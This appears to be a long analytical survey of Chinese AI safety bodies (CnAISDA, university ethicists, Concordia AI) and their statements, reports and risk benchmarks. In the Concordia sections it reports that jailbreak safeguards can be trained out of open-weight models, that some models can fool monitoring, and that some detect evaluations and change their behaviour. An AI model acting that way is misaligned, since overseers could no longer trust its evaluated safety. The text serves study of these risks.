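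Yao gave Chinese audiences the same message more bluntly. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." The conference was prominent and officially supported, so a scientist of his rank could evidently say such things in public. Yao's standing helped, as Xi had recently praised his scientific work in a public letter to him.

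The London statement deals mostly with a nearer danger. The scientists, who met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They thought some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could keep it from harming society as a whole. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Tsinghua AIR published the text in Chinese and English.

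| Task | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Leading AI countries build their own ability to test models for attack skills | The same, for whether models help experts or novices cause harm |
| Release | Agreed danger thresholds trigger tests and delays, under a legal compact | Authorities get early access to test the riskiest systems, with oversight in tiers like those for laboratories |
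| Access | Identity checks for the most capable models; early access for defenders | Only vetted users get the most dangerous capabilities and data until defences improve |
| Open models | Delay matters most here, because release is irreversible | Developers filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data |
| Defence | Governments strengthen critical infrastructure and share warnings | Governments require screening of orders for synthetic genetic material |

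The demand for a legal compact goes well beyond agile governance, because the compact would set some limits before anyone was harmed. It would also affect China directly, since many of the leading developers of open models are Chinese. Filtering the training data is a weaker remedy. The scientists expect it only to slow the spread of dangerous knowledge, and they want more research on how well it works at full scale.

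The scientists mention loss of control only near the end of the statement, as one of the broader risks governments should prepare for. This makes the statement easier to act on, because the American and Chinese governments both have reason to fear terrorists with better weapons, whatever they think of superintelligence. Still, the statement commits only its signatories, and the scientists complain in it that they had already warned of AI outpacing the world's preparations.

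### Rival bids for a national institute

When Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes (AISIs) in November 2023, some of these scientists and policy scholars wanted a Chinese counterpart. Tegmark suggested one at BAAI's conference in June 2024, and several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea. Yao and Zhang called for an institute in July. That same month, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks the system would address.

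Several groups tried to become the national institute. A Shanghai body opened in July 2024 and Zeng Yi's Beijing-AISI in September. Beijing-AISI hosted visitors from Britain's institute in October, which Elmgren and Guest saw as part of its bid to become the national institute. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the UN about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", nearly five months before a body of that name debuted.

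The competition was probably one reason for the delay. Elmgren and Guest suggest two others. A government that wanted to lead on AI governance might not want to copy an institution that Britain and the United States had invented. And if it founded an institute to join the international network, the Americans might refuse to admit it. The network had ten members when it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not one of them, though some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting.

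CnAISDA avoided choosing a winner. I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted its launch on 11 February 2025, as a side event at the AI summit in Paris. It has eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- BAAI and CASIA;
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is the industry ministry's think tank, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which the ministry also oversees.

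Neither the Shanghai body nor Beijing-AISI is on the list. Singer and colleagues were most surprised by the inclusion of CCID, which had done little international work on AI. They suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry among the many people concerned with safety.

The network's name reflects the same attempt to balance the two, with "safety" before "development" in English and the reverse in Chinese. The Chinese name also more accurately calls it a research "network" rather than an association. The network listed an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Its website was only in English, and several links did not work when DigiChina looked at it.

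### Representation abroad and work at home

Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Britain's institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tested companies' models. CnAISDA appeared to have no money or researchers of its own, and no plans to test models independently. Some of its members ran tests, but they had already been doing so before the network existed. Singer and colleagues thought the government supported the network mostly to take part in international discussions, though they considered the scientists' concern genuine.

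The founding document fits this reading. It calls for a UN-centred framework and an active role for safety institutes. It also calls on scientists and governments to agree on "red lines" and set early-warning thresholds for systems that could threaten human survival. Nearly all of it concerns cooperation between countries, and it does not require CnAISDA to examine Chinese models.

The network's members launched its first notable domestic product, a set of safety commitments for Chinese companies, at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. CAICT led the work. The text builds on commitments that 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed with the industry ministry's alliance in December 2024. According to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), which reproduces the text in full, the new version added material on international cooperation and frontier risks.

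| Commitment | What companies promise |
|---|---|
| Management | Name a person responsible for safety, form a team and set "realistic" limits on risk |
| Testing | Have specialists attack models before release or update to find weaknesses |
| Data | Detect poisoned training data and protect users' information |
| Infrastructure | Test systems against intrusion and prepare for emergencies |
| Transparency | Publish what a model can do, its limits and its likely risks |
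| Frontier risks | Research and prevent the abuse of advanced systems in high-risk settings |
| International cooperation | Share experience of managing risks and help narrow the AI divide |

Several of these promises, such as naming a person responsible or publishing a model's limitations, are specific enough for an outsider to check. The promise on risk limits is much weaker, because each company sets its own limits and no clause requires it to stop developing or withhold a model that exceeds them. The clause on frontier risks covers abuse by people but does not mention loss of control, the danger that worries Xue most.

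That autumn, Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, noted that DeepSeek had joined the first round of commitments but not the second. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed similar international commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and testing. Without published results, the Chinese commitments show only what companies were willing to sign.

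Fu had written that CnAISDA had government support, without saying whose. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, later publicly confirmed that the state backed it. The head of one of the commission's centres also spoke at the July 2025 meeting. But in their autumn article, Singer and colleagues still found no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

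By July 2026 the network was giving more attention to how to test models. It invited more than 70 people, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, to a closed meeting in Shanghai. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automating the evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for grading safety capability. Yao named three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves.

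The members did all this work, and CnAISDA itself convened the meeting. The 2025 reading has therefore held up fairly well, though the commitments are partly an exception. Even abroad, the network has achieved less than its founders wanted. It gave China a counterpart to the other safety institutes but not a full place among them. In October 2026 Xue was still complaining that the institutes were divided into blocs, that the international network was not inclusive, and that India was preparing a separate one for developing countries.

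### Xue Lan's case for "safe zones"

Xue made the case for cooperation to an American audience on 29 April 2026, in a public discussion at the Capitol in Washington. Sanders had invited him and Zeng, who both joined online, to speak with Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. All four agreed that prominent warnings about human extinction were not exaggerated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

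Xue gave three reasons why governments had done so little together: the risks are uncertain, technology changes faster than rules do, and rivalry makes it hard for the main AI powers to agree. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that he accepted the rivalry was real but proposed "safe zones" within it, where scientists from both countries could work on safety standards, technology and emergency protocols. He argued that this was in each country's own interest because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe."

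Xue also rejected the idea that China and the United States are in an AI race, because a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries in the lead. His other statements that year make this less convincing. In July he told People's Daily that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to develop large models. In his speech on cars and AI, he described a long-term competition between whole industrial systems and called the right institutions a foundation for China's rise as a country that shapes technology. He seems to object to a race for the most powerful model at the expense of safety, rather than to competition itself.

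The event quickly drew criticism in Washington. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* collects the reactions. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's approach a dangerous fantasy, and Fox News accused him of "cozying up" to Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Bessent's objection is the hardest for Xue to answer, because he does want China to help set the standard, and his assurance that safety is neutral ground won't persuade an American who distrusts Beijing.

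Xue has become more definite about control of AI. He told People's Daily that people must keep ultimate control of AI systems and must never hand over value judgements to them. He accepts that AI may become a partner, but he does not give it the claims to privacy or survival that Zeng would grant a future superintelligence. He was most concerned about models that improve themselves without human engineers, a stage he said "must be avoided". When the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, he described this danger but did not endorse a pause.

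His practical proposal for the new official US-China dialogue is more modest. In October 2026 he expected the first round to prioritise a system for the two countries to notify each other of risks from frontier models. He thought this was technical enough to build some basic trust while they kept competing.

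## University ethicists at Peking University, the Academy of Social Sciences and Fudan

Xue Lan said in 2026 that people must never hand over value judgements to AI. Several Chinese philosophers had spent years studying how machines already influence those judgements. They worked at a Peking University centre with American funding, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and, from 2022, at a new institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Their best arguments concern systems that people were already using, while their later work on superintelligence is more ambitious but less convincing.

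### The Berggruen centre and its fellows

The Berggruen China Center opened at Peking University on 19 December 2018 (Huang, 2018, *Peking University Berggruen Research Center founded*). Its partner, the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, committed $25.5 million. Song Bing, who led the institute's work in China, became co-director. The institute's *Berggruen China Center 2020 Annual Report* names the other co-director as Liu Zhe, the philosopher who, with Zeng Yi and Cambridge researchers, wrote the 2020 paper on barriers to cooperation.

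The centre works mainly through fellowships, which bring scientists and philosophers together. Duan Weiwen of CASS and the science fiction author Hao Jingfang joined in 2020, according to Warp, Weft, and Way's *Year-end Review from Berggruen China Center*. Another group of fellows from the pandemic years included Chen Xiaoping, the roboticist behind the three-level plan for AI ethics. The Berggruen Institute announced that he wanted to develop a new concept of innovation from Daoist, Confucian and ancient Greek thought.

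For 2026–27 the centre chose six fellows from 200 applicants. The Berggruen Institute lists Fu Xinyi, a Fudan scholar of Buddhism, among them. He plans to ask what the Consciousness-Only school, which traces the world people experience to their own minds, can contribute to thinking about AI. Luo Huan, a neuroscientist, will look for a way to assess whether a machine is conscious that is based on biology.

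MERICS concluded in 2021 that the centre actively promoted the party-state's ideas and model of government to foreigners, citing conferences the centre had hosted with government-affiliated think tanks. This makes the centre an unlikely sponsor of research critical of the Chinese state, but it is no reason to dismiss the fellows' research.

### A Confucian argument about human nature

The centre and the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence held a forum in Hangzhou on 6 June, apparently in 2021. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* summarises the talks. Zhu Jing, dean of humanities at Xiamen University, began with an ancient dispute among Chinese philosophers. Mencius held that people are born with moral inclinations towards benevolence, righteousness, propriety and wisdom. Xunzi, another Confucian, thought that human nature was bad but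 that people could transform it through conscious effort.

Zhu's own view has elements of both. He regards human nature as stable but open to change through evolution and culture, and he believes civilisation advances when people strengthen its good side. He also regards AI as "a projection and extension of human nature". From these premises, he concludes that developers need to understand human nature thoroughly, and that good AI should help people overcome their flaws, such as a tendency to attack those who disagree with them.

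The second premise also creates a problem for his conclusion. If AI is a projection of human nature, it will probably reproduce people's hostility along with their kindness, and Zhu gives no method for separating the two. Xunzi may be the better guide, because he thought goodness came from deliberate training. A modern follower would put great effort into correcting a machine rather than expect it to pick up good character from human examples. Zhu does not go this far, and leaves open whether AI could reduce prejudice.

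He also warned against treating AI too much like a person, a habit he thought might have the same psychological roots as religion and belief in conspiracy theories. His warning is useful for anyone attracted to Zeng's idea of harmony between people and living machines.

Tobias Rees, who directed a Berggruen programme on changing ideas of the human, made a more radical argument. He argued that European thinkers of the 17th century defined people by their reason, which they believed animals and machines lacked, and that machine learning has broken this exclusive link between people and intelligence. Ethical rules that still assume the link may therefore be misdirected, so Rees wanted philosophers to rethink the concept of the human first. But someone refused a loan by a faulty algorithm has a good complaint under either the old concept or a new one, and shouldn't have to wait for philosophers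 to revise it.

Chen argued that ethical limits on commercial innovation can solve simple problems, such as an unfair algorithm, but do nothing for needs that are not profitable enough, such as care for the elderly. He called for innovation that combines market and non-market resources justly.

### Duan Weiwen on specific risks and public participation

Duan led the Science, Technology and Society Research Center at CASS in 2021, when MERICS described him as one of China's most prominent thinkers on the ethics of AI and big data. He wanted ethicists to deal with risks in particular applications instead of writing abstract rules, and the public to take part. He explained much of his reasoning in a talk in Hangzhou, which the Berggruen Institute reported at length.

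Duan's first premise is that data give some people power over others. Companies record what people do, infer what they are like and act on those inferences. If more men than women watch Argentine football, a system may label a woman who watches it as male. Duan calls unfavourable records that stay with someone "data scars". Most people do not know where the data come from or how others use them.

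Duan's second premise comes from the sociologist William Ogburn, who called the delay before law, ethics and custom catch up with a new technology "culture lag". Duan's example was Tesla, then in a dispute over data. Assisted driving requires constantly recording the road and the inside of the car, and he thought neither law nor ethics was ready for it. An engineer could not work out which recordings to delete from a general principle of respect for privacy. Someone has to examine the particular product and reduce the harm before settled rules exist.

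Finally, Duan asked whether institutions should be free to use past data to set a person's future opportunities, a practice he called "possibility management". Existing law and ethics did not settle the question, so he called for a new social contract and encouraged everyone to consider what future they wanted. He also valued the practical knowledge people gain from living with a technology.

The case for examining specific applications is strong. Public participation is harder to arrange because people cannot object to a label they don't know about. Companies would first have to disclose how they classify people. Some evidence suggests that public pressure works once people know. In 2019 a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing face recognition at its entrance, and won. MERICS links such disputes to the closer attention lawmakers then paid to the technology. Duan, however,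 wanted the public involved before the harm occurred. In his talk he also named American companies, such as Google and Facebook, as the powerful collectors of data, and Chinese citizens have far less chance of questioning their own police.

### The Fudan institute

Fudan University founded its institute with the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of scientific societies, and inaugurated it on 13 November 2022, later than the other centres. Fudan's *CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future* presents the institute as a response to the opinions on science ethics that the Party and the State Council issued that March. The philosopher Wang Guoyu heads the institute.

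The institute has eight full-time researchers, five postdoctoral fellows and 13 graduate students. They study the ethics of AI, medicine and brain technology, and the use of digital tools in ethics. The institute supports a master's programme in applied ethics and advises the government. The science ministry has accepted its guidelines on AI in medical research and clinical practice.

### How general models come between people and the world

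Two months before the institute opened, Wang published *通用模型的伦理与治理*, an analysis of "general models", with Teng Yan and Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to fund the work. Teng, Wang and Wang (2022) use the term for large models, such as GPT-3 and BAAI's WuDao, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They emphasise that some of these models' abilities emerge in training without anyone designing them. They also point out that many products rely on the same few models, so a fault in one model can spread to every product built on it.

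Their main argument begins with how a language model learns which words tend to occur together. After "bread and", it may suggest "jam". A model therefore reflects its training data, which are a partial and sometimes prejudiced record of the world. For example, when OpenAI tested its image model CLIP on 10,000 photographs of faces, the model was more likely to associate men and people under 20 with crime, and women with the job of nanny.

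The next step uses the American philosopher Don Ihde's account of several ways technology affects people's experience of the world. People look through glasses, which have to be transparent, and hardly notice them, so the glasses become almost part of the body. People read a gauge, which has to be accurate, to learn about something they cannot observe directly.

Teng and her co-authors argue that people use general models in both ways, which creates a new relation of "human–model (data)–world". Models do not yet meet either requirement. They are unreliable as gauges because they reflect the data rather than the world, and they are not transparent because nobody can fully follow how they turn input into output. People who rely on a model to teach children or help a judge may therefore get a distorted picture without noticing. Teng, Wang and Wang conclude that people must do more to check what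 models produce.

They also examined how developers tried to correct the distortion. One popular tool, Perspective API, scored the "toxicity" of a text by asking volunteers whether it was offensive. If six out of ten said yes, the text scored 0.6. The score measures what share of people object, not how badly the text might hurt someone, so a mild insult that annoys everyone would score higher than a vicious one that only its targets recognise. It also depends on who the volunteers are. The three scholars proposed ethics committees with members from several disciplines, outside review, and attention to values at every stage of development. They also worried that companies such as OpenAI alone decided which uses of their models to allow.

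The argument has held up well, except that comparing AI to a mirror leaves out companies' intentions. Companies increasingly train their models to give the kinds of answers they prefer. People therefore see the world partly through a company's judgement as well as through a mass of old text, which makes outside review more important.

### Fudan's 2026 report on superintelligence

In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at the institute published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence. They reject three common assumptions: that AI develops continuously, that it is only a tool, and that officials can sort its risks into fixed levels. Duan was one of the advisers, and by then held research posts at CASS centres for cultural development and for AI research.

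Yang and his colleagues separate "empirical" risks, such as false information, from "ontological" ones, which change how people exist. They explain the second kind using the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that people become who they are inside shared spaces, from the "bubble" of two lovers to a whole nation. An AI system can now form such a space with a person. They call the resulting danger "spherical risk" because it grows inside a relationship rather than coming from outside it.

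Their main example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in 2025 and killed himself about two months later. His father sued Google. The case is a serious reason to study emotional dependence, but it involves a chatbot already on the market, not a superintelligence. A regulator could also count such cases and require companies to prevent them, so the case does not support the team's suggestion that ordinary risk assessment is useless.

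The proposed remedy is a contract between people and machines. When an AI system meets a moral conflict it cannot resolve, it should stop and ask a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. To detect such conflicts, the team would compare the model with a reference model as each word or word fragment *xₜ* arrives. The loss *L*(*xₜ*) is high when the model did not expect *xₜ*, and *L*₀(*xₜ*) is the same measure for the reference model. The system adds up the differences:

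*F* = Σₜ [*L*(*xₜ*) − *L*₀(*xₜ*)]

If *F* exceeded a threshold τ, a second program would examine the conflict. Suppose one rule requires a rescuer to break down a door and another forbids entering a private home. Anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, so the program would use a four-valued logic and mark the act as "both" required and forbidden. It would then look for a higher goal that reconciles the rules. If it found none, it would write an explanation for the committee, whose decision would become a new rule.

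Pausing to ask people is sensible, but *F* is a poor way to decide when to pause because it measures how surprising the words are, not how difficult the moral question is. A harmless poem in an unusual dialect could trigger a pause, while a plainly worded request to cheat a pensioner might not. A long enough conversation could also trigger one if the model did only slightly worse than the reference, because the differences accumulate. The team hopes to detect at least 90% of conflicts and to extend the scheme worldwide within three years, but reports no experiment suggesting that either is possible.

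Yang and colleagues also imagine an "ethicist AI" that would oversee the contract, map where cultures agree and disagree, and call everyone together when the terms stopped working. A superintelligence and a person who had refused all technological enhancement would have equal votes on changes. They argue that without equality the contract would be only a command, which a superintelligence would have no reason to obey because it would be stronger than people. But that strength would also let it ignore a vote it lost. Equal votes also conflict with the promise elsewhere in the report that people will keep the final decision.

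The team draws most directly on Chinese thought when discussing timing. The *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination text, warns that someone who treads on frost should expect solid ice. The philosopher Han Feizi told of the physician Bian Que, who repeatedly warned a ruler about a spreading disease. The ruler ignored him until no treatment could help. The team uses this story as a guide for regulators.

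| Where the disease is | Bian Que's treatment | Proposed response to AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under the skin | Hot compresses | Ethical guidance |
| In the flesh | Needles | Some compulsory measures |
| In the stomach and intestines | Medicine | Stronger compulsory rules |
| In the marrow | None | Law |

This corrects a weakness in systems that assign each product a fixed level of risk, which don't account for minor problems that grow. But the scheme brings in the law only at the stage where the physician gives up. It also assumes that danger develops gradually, whereas the team insists elsewhere that superintelligence will be a sudden break, in which case there may be no early symptoms to treat.

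The Beijing AI Principles had called only for research on superintelligence and "strategic designs", and Wang's 2022 paper dealt with existing models. The 2026 report adds a detailed but unconvincing account of the rules people and a superintelligence might share. Zeng's group had already published duties for both sides in 2023, but Yang and his colleagues pay more attention to how the two sides would settle disputes and revise the rules.

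### Concepts and working systems

In 2021, MERICS criticised Chinese AI ethics research for mostly staying general and rarely examining real applications, and the 2026 report is open to the same criticism. MERICS based its judgement on papers in the largest database of Chinese academic journals. It acknowledged exceptions, such as a book by Guo Rui of Renmin University on the ethical risks of particular uses, including targeted marketing, recommendation algorithms and "smart courts".

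The 2022 paper is a partial exception because it discusses faults in named models, although other researchers did the experiments. A booklet that accompanied the 2026 report also contains a more usable test. In *放心与放大*, Yang and Li (2026) start from a Tencent research institute slogan about reassuring people and enlarging their abilities. They propose that AI has enlarged someone's abilities only if the person can still solve similar problems without it, which a school could check with an ordinary exam.

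Fudan's clearest exception is Mirror, an AI system that helps ethics committees review research. Wang's institute built it with Fudan computer scientists and introduced it in July 2025. According to Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025), the system regularly collects new regulations, matches them to a project's documents, and writes a report that marks possible risks and quotes the relevant passages. Its language model, with 8 billion parameters, is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers without sending confidential files elsewhere.

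A second version appeared in July 2026, at the same Shanghai forum as the superintelligence report. It focuses on medical AI, partly because of that year's new rules on ethics review. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that the university and a national test base led by its Zhongshan Hospital are using the system. The developers have calibrated it for basic research and medical AI, and are still working on the rules for five other areas, such as organ transplants.

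Mirror is meant to assist committees, not replace them, and could save them a lot of routine reading. It checks what applicants write about a project against the rules but does not test the medical AI itself, so a system that misreads scans could still pass if its developers described it well.

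## Concordia AI, a safety organisation outside the state and the universities

Concordia AI is an independent organisation in Beijing, not run by any ministry, academy or university. It compares AI models by testing their dangerous abilities and safeguards. It began with the risks of advanced AI, whereas most Chinese bodies founded around the same time began with ethics or governance. Much of what English-speaking readers know about AI safety in China comes from its staff's writing.

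### Brian Tse and the founding

Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI safety, according to *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he said he had been working at a deep-learning hardware start-up when DeepMind's AlphaGo program made him think about how societies should govern AI. He went to Britain and became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford University. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release GPT-2, an early language model.

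Tse then returned to Beijing and helped BAAI develop one of the first sets of ethics principles from a Chinese institution, presumably the Beijing AI Principles. He founded Concordia "around that time", so in 2019 or soon after. Kwan Yee Ng, who manages its work with the United Nations, the AI summits and unofficial dialogues, had been a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Both had spent time in British research groups concerned about the dangers of very capable AI.

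*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts catastrophic risk from frontier AI at the centre of Concordia's purpose, whereas research on superintelligence was the last of 15 principles at BAAI. Concordia differs only partly from the other centres, because it also works on governance and Tse had worked on ethics principles too. But Concordia did not have to fit long-term risk into a programme that a ministry or university had designed for something else.

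Concordia calls itself an independent social enterprise. The Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a start-up. Neither term shows who owns or funds it, and Concordia's description of itself in the 2026 framework does not include its funders or income. This gap matters because Concordia both advises AI developers and compares their models, and readers cannot tell whether any of those companies pay for its advice.

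### Advice to developers and officials

Tse told the podcast that Concordia takes part in national committees on safety standards and advises government bodies. Its work with developers is easier to follow because it produces public documents. In July 2025, Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, and the laboratory released test results alongside it. AI Frontiers judged that this work built on the best practices of other countries. The framework's "red lines" are outcomes that developers must not accept, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards.

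Many of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling the model, and the developer loses that control once anyone can download the model's weights (its parameters). In November 2026 Concordia therefore wrote a companion framework for such "open-weight" models with Z.AI, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua. Z.AI had signed the international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, when it was called Zhipu AI.

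Before a model's release, the drafters ask where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software. On a company's server, it might refuse to help a criminal, and the company could close the account of a user who kept trying. But someone who has downloaded the weights can train the refusals away and pass on the altered copy. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should act at lower levels of dangerous ability than developers of closed ones.

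They also discuss accidents. Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. If the original developer later finds a flaw, the correction reaches only the users who install it.

The framework's treatment of loss of control is less convincing. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though they promise to add it if the evidence changes. Yet one of the flaws they fear will spread through downloaded models is an ability to fool monitoring, which is closely related to loss of control. Z.AI also has a stake in whether open release is seen as increasing this risk, since it publishes open-weight models.

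### Forums and reports in English

Concordia AI has held a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai every year since at least 2024. The speakers in July 2026 included Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, according to Concordia's English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia also co-hosted workshops on open-weight models in Paris and Shanghai that year, and its new framework draws on both workshops.

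Its leaders also take part in other people's projects. According to Concordia AI, Tse called at the 2024 Seoul summit for countries to agree on countermeasures and on the biggest risks that safety tests should cover. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with many others. He also sat on the steering committee for the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, with Bengio, Stuart Russell, Xue and Andrew Yao. Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired. These ties let Concordia take part in foreign discussions without needing an invitation from a Chinese ministry.

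Concordia's reporting in English began to reach a wide audience in October 2023 with *State of AI Safety in China*, which was followed by new editions in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Its staff also maintain public databases of Chinese policy documents, technical papers and safety evaluations. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia's newsletter covered export controls, a new safety department at ByteDance and the staged release of a Chinese model, among other subjects.

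This work is valuable for details that are hard to find elsewhere in English. For example, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024, explains how a Chinese company gets permission to offer a chatbot to the public. The company tests the model against a bank of questions, regulators test it before release, and both the provincial and the national internet authorities must approve it. The authorities had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024. A foreign reader who knew only the voluntary principles of 2019 would have badly underestimated how much the government already controlled public AI services.

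### How the risk monitoring platform works

The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, Concordia's most technical product, tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia describes it in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* as the first such platform in China to concentrate on catastrophic risks. Its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

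For each area, the staff run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some measure what a model can do, and others measure whether it refuses dangerous requests or behaves honestly.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful in cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2, exploitation test | Exploiting flaws in software | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
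| CyBench | Hacking exercises | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding faults in laboratory procedures | Four models beat human experts |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused over 80% of them; 35% refused under 20% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

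The results on ability go into a Capability Score, and those on safeguards and honesty go into a Safety Score, where higher is better. A Risk Index combines the two, rising with the Capability Score and falling with the Safety Score. Concordia leaves the exact calculation to its full report, but its published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrate the opposite effects of the two scores.

GPT-5 at its high setting scored 71.5 on a test of understanding DNA and protein sequences, compared with 79 for human experts. That is about 91% of the expert score, which would raise its Capability Score for biology. But OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80 on resistance to jailbreaks, and their Risk Indices stayed low in all four areas. A model that knew as much biology but answered most harmful requests would have a much higher index.

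Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier". If *C* is a model's Capability Score and *S* its Safety Score, model *i* is on the frontier when there is no other model *j* for which

*Cⱼ* > *Cᵢ* and *Sⱼ* < *Sᵢ*

In an imaginary example, model A scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, model B scores 70 and 60, and model C scores 90 and 85. B is off the frontier because A is both more capable and less safe. C is on it, despite its good safeguards, because no other model is more capable. For the same reason, the most capable model is always on the frontier, however safe it is. This weakens Concordia's finding that most models on the frontier are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, since they would often be there for their capability alone. Concordia also found that reasoning models were far more capable than others but only about as safe, which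 is more informative.

In figures from 2025, the highest Risk Index reached by any model had risen over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. But this measure is a running maximum, so it can never fall, and a single badly protected model can raise it. The trend differed between developers. Claude and GPT models stayed at low risk, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had early spikes in the areas other than loss of control and then improved, and xAI's Grok had a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk.

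### The 2026 results and the limits of public benchmarks

Concordia AI reported on 29 May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to refuse known kinds of harmful request and check fairly easily whether it does. They have no similarly simple test for whether a model will stay honest and accept correction over a long task.

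Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Safeguards against misuse could have improved over the same period if the models' abilities grew faster. The new version may also have changed the tests or the scale, which could explain part of the rise.

Questions from public benchmarks can end up in the data on which developers train new models. A model may then do well because the answers were in its training data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a similar service, keeps its test items private for this reason, but this means outsiders cannot inspect the questions or repeat the test, as they can with a public benchmark.

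Keeping questions private does not stop models from recognising a test. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report warned in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues had raised this problem in 2021, and it matters most for loss of control. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of that danger, but a high honesty score from such a model would not show that it is honest in real use.

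The Safety Score also rates each model as its developer released it. In 2025 Concordia found open-weight and closed models about equally safe, except in biology. This comparison overstates how safe open-weight models are because, as Concordia's later framework explains, users can remove their safeguards. Even with its safeguards intact, a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests still answers one in five, and a determined user can reword a refused request and try again.

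### Independence under political constraints

Chinese standards for AI *anquan* cover political content as well as physical danger. A 2024 technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, calls for developers to test for content that violates "core socialist values". It also mentions deception and self-replication as long-term risks. The advocacy group Human Rights in China cites research finding that officials increasingly write political requirements into the standards for generative AI (HRIC, 2026). Developers then restrict or remove material that departs from the Party's account before anyone sees it.

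An organisation that advises on Chinese standards has to work within this system. The four areas on Concordia's platform avoid the conflict, because Chinese officials and foreign scientists can agree that a model should not help someone make a biological weapon. But the platform does not cover censorship or surveillance, so a model with an excellent Safety Score could still mislead users about Chinese politics. In its review of 2024, Concordia accurately described the political tests as "domestic concerns" and did not criticise them.

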